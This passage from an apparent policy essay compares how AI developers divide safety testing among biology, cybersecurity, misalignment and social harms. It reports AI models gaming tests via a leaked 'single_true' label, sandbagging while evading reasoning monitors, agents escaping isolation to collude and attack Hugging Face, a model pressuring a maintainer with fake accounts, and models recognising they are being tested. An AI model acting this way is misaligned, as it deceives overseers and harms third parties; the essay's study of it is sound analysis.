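| Cyberattack | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AI self-improvement | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Misalignment and monitoring | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Biology's share of the total | 26% | 37% | 29% |

Of OpenAI's three tracked categories, biology has the most tests on both 2026 models. The number of biology tests kept growing, but their share of all tests rose at first and then fell because OpenAI added so many tests of misalignment. Excluding the misalignment tests, biology's share rose from 38% to 48%. Whether biology is taking up a growing share of the tests therefore depends on whether tests outside OpenAI's tracked categories are included.

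Two of the ten biology tests in the Astra figures are about to be retired, which would leave eight. The six cyber tests do not include the long attacks on a real browser and operating system that OpenAI's experts supervised, and those attacks probably took more effort than several question sets together. The misalignment figure is the least certain because one suite of monitoring tests contains many smaller ones, and counting those separately would give a much higher total.

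A test can also be worth little and still add one to the count. In one of the biology tests being retired, the model had to find the one protein design out of five that worked, without being told that only one did. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, has too few repeatable tests to include in the table, but its headings can be compared with the Astra card's. It discussed twelve kinds of risk, with weapons of every type under one heading and separate headings for privacy, influence operations and economic effects. None of the Astra card's seven chapters of test results is about those last three subjects. Much of its space goes to chapters on alignment, monitoring and resistance to manipulation by attackers, and to sections on cyberattack and biology that are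 far longer than in the GPT-4 card. The list of risks has narrowed since 2023, but biology is only one of several subjects that grew.

### What government institutes have published

Government testers publish many of their findings through developers' system cards. The UK AI Security Institute helped examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment and tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for hacking. It also studied misalignment in Astra and whether monitors could follow the model's reasoning. Its American counterpart tested GPT-5.5 in both biology and cybersecurity. The British institute also works on biological safeguards, but biology results are the ones a government is most likely to keep secret, so these examples can't show how its staff divide their time.

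Budgets don't show other threats losing out to engineered pathogens either. In 2023 the British government gave the body that became the AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million for all its work. The government's priorities were clearer in February 2025, when it renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government was openly giving some harms less attention, but in favour of a broad security agenda that included cyberattacks and crime as well as biological weapons.

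### Bias, pollution and the people who moderate content

Testing still covers everyday harms. OpenAI ran simulated conversations with Astra about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and checked whether the model followed six sets of rules for users under 18. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, many adapted from real conversations. The tests measure how often the model breaks OpenAI's rules, but finding out whether its users come to harm would take a long study of real people.

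Effects on society get less attention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scored evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand fully.

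Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They found outside studies by searching for these subjects, so nearly every study was bound to address at least one of them, whereas they included developers' reports regardless of subject. The decline over time is harder to explain this way. Environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. Meta scored the maximum for its work on bias with Llama 2 in 2023, but no more than 1 for any later Llama model in the sample. Only about 12% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

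In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed people who build models at companies and non-profits. One company employee said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and "it's something we downplay". Another thought companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Several people said that good tests for some of these harms don't exist. The first employee said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us".

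Reuel and colleagues quote no interviewee who blamed work on biological weapons. This is weak evidence, because the interviews were few and not meant to be representative, but the reasons people gave would apply just as strongly at a company unaware of the engineered-pathogen scenario.

The scores are consistent with this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all test for biological risk, averaged 0.90 across the seven subjects. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, for which the Future of Life Institute found no description of biology tests, averaged 0.46. This is weak evidence, because there are only seven companies and the first four are richer and can afford more of every kind of testing. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that companies simply give up a test for bias for each biology test they run. Anthropic scored only 0.51, though, so a company can test severe risks in great depth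 and still report little about social effects.

### What 272 experts put at the top

The case that other risks are being crowded out looks stronger when the tests are compared with a list of risks that weren't chosen for their testability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see how the group answered and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over 2025 to 2030 and expected the most severe harm from five: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information.

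Developers test for some of these under other names. The study defines false or misleading information as errors that AI spreads inadvertently. OpenAI measures something close to this when it replays conversations in which users had reported factual mistakes. But no test of a model can measure competition between companies or centralisation of power, so more money for evaluation teams would not fill the gap.

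Competition still affects the tests. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models, had three days with Astra. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish testing how well monitors track Astra when it works as an agent, and it said its analysis lacked depth because time was limited. Risks compete for testing when the time before a release is short, and a rival's release date can cause that shortage even at a company that spends nothing on biology.

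The study can't show where pathogens rank, because it groups them with other threats. One category covers cyberattacks, the development of any weapon and other mass harm. Another, dangerous capabilities, also includes weapons development and hacking, along with persuasion and self-proliferation. An expert worried only about cyberattacks could have raised both scores without considering biology.

Its threshold for catastrophe is also broad. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. On average the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

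1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

They are not independent, and several overlap, so the true implied figure is lower. Even so, either these experts were very pessimistic or many of them had in mind something much less deadly than a pandemic. The ranking shows that people who study AI worry about more than the dangers a laboratory can measure, but it is poor evidence that any of those other dangers deserves more tests than biology.

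### Whether attention runs out

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described how social problems compete for attention in places such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations. Each place has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once, because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many hours. Dramatic, new problems tend to win, but people tire of repetition, so a problem needs fresh drama to keep its place. On this account, engineered pathogens would take attention away from something less vivid.

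Psychologists have a similar idea about individuals, the "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber used to explain why concern about one risk can fall as concern about another rises. The evidence is mixed. Weber and other researchers found that people paid less attention to climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic but did not worry about it less, so worry and attention need separate tests.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran such a test for AI in 2025. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more.

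This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias or fraud, at least in the short term. We can't infer much from it about a company's testing budget, because an evaluator who spends a week on one risk has less time for the others, even though people can worry about several at once. A few managers divide up that time, and they have heard warnings about biology for years, so they may not react like members of the public who have just read a headline.

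Work on one risk can also help with others. OpenAI's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity share much of their design, so work on one partly serves the other. Anthropic likewise released Claude Fable 5.1 with added safeguards that cover both fields. Tests can also be reused. OpenAI used an existing set of questions about weapons-relevant knowledge to check whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model.

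OpenAI had instructed Astra to do this, so the experiment does not show that the model sandbags without being told to. But it shows why biology testers should want more research on loss of control. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 90% of the time when the model doesn't hide it and never raises a false alarm. If no models hide the ability, one that passes has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. If one dangerous model in five hides it successfully, the same test detects only 72% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has about a 22% chance of being dangerous.

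Tests in different fields can share only some resources, because the most expensive parts of the testing differ. For biology, OpenAI consulted 14 outside specialists about what scores should cause concern and bought or borrowed unpublished laboratory data. For cybersecurity, it needed people who could judge whether an attack on a browser was real.

### Two accidents in one summer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score the test.

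The same month, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

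Both accidents happened during cyber tests, so neither organisation had neglected cyber testing. A model that can break into systems is dangerous to test in a way that a model answering virology questions is not. The separation between the test and the outside world failed, as did the assumption that a model would stay within its task.

The Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, had already noticed part of the weakness. It criticised companies for paying too little attention to the risks of using new models internally, and noted that outsiders had finished testing GPT-5.5 only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI had found no evidence that GPT-5.5 could work independently for long enough to copy itself out or sabotage research. That may have been right, but the finding did not cover the models OpenAI would train next.

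OpenAI's attention to malicious customers may have delayed its preparation for what its own agents could do. In June 2025, the company was increasing its safety tests because it expected its next models to help novices make biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). Senior staff might have considered the risks from agents sooner if they had been less occupied with that danger.

Anthropic's record makes this explanation less convincing. Misalignment had taken up far more pages than biology in its cards for over a year, and by May 2026 it was one of three areas in Anthropic's formal policy tests. More pages, and probably more tests of the same kind, were not enough to stop its model from attacking a stranger's project. The missing work was mostly stronger isolation and constant monitoring, which take security engineers and computing power. Biology doesn't compete much for either. Pressure to release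 models quickly is at least as plausible a cause of the delay, and the two accidents don't show which explanation is right.

### Tests written after the event

Within weeks of the accidents, by the time Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI had new tests modelled on them. In one, the model faces extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby system it has no permission to touch. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55% of attempts, and Astra in none. In another, the model comes across a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of attempts, and Astra in none.

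The UK AI Security Institute built a test from recent attacks on real software projects, with every website and tool simulated. Astra behaved much worse in this test, taking malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. Its actions included inventing identities to deceive software developers. The institute is still investigating whether Astra attacked partly because it detected that the setting was fake.

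Tests like these may prepare developers mainly for a repeat of what happened in July. OpenAI acknowledges that its cheating test covers only two planted targets and can't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Astra may also have recognised that some of the tests were tests. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, it mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour it saw was not substantial evidence either way.

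Biology testing has grown without any comparable accident. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three new tests of advanced biological prediction, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for models that might help experts create a new pathogen. It was adding the tests for loss of control at the same time, so testing in one area did not visibly reduce testing in the other.

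A hypothetical scenario can therefore change a developer's priorities, as it did for biology before anyone had died. An accident seems to change them faster and to give testers a more exact idea of what to look for. The harm from waiting for an accident depends on the danger. Hugging Face could repair its systems after the break-in, and the institute could study its own mistake. But after the release of a contagious pathogen, a better test would come too late for many of the people it was meant to protect.
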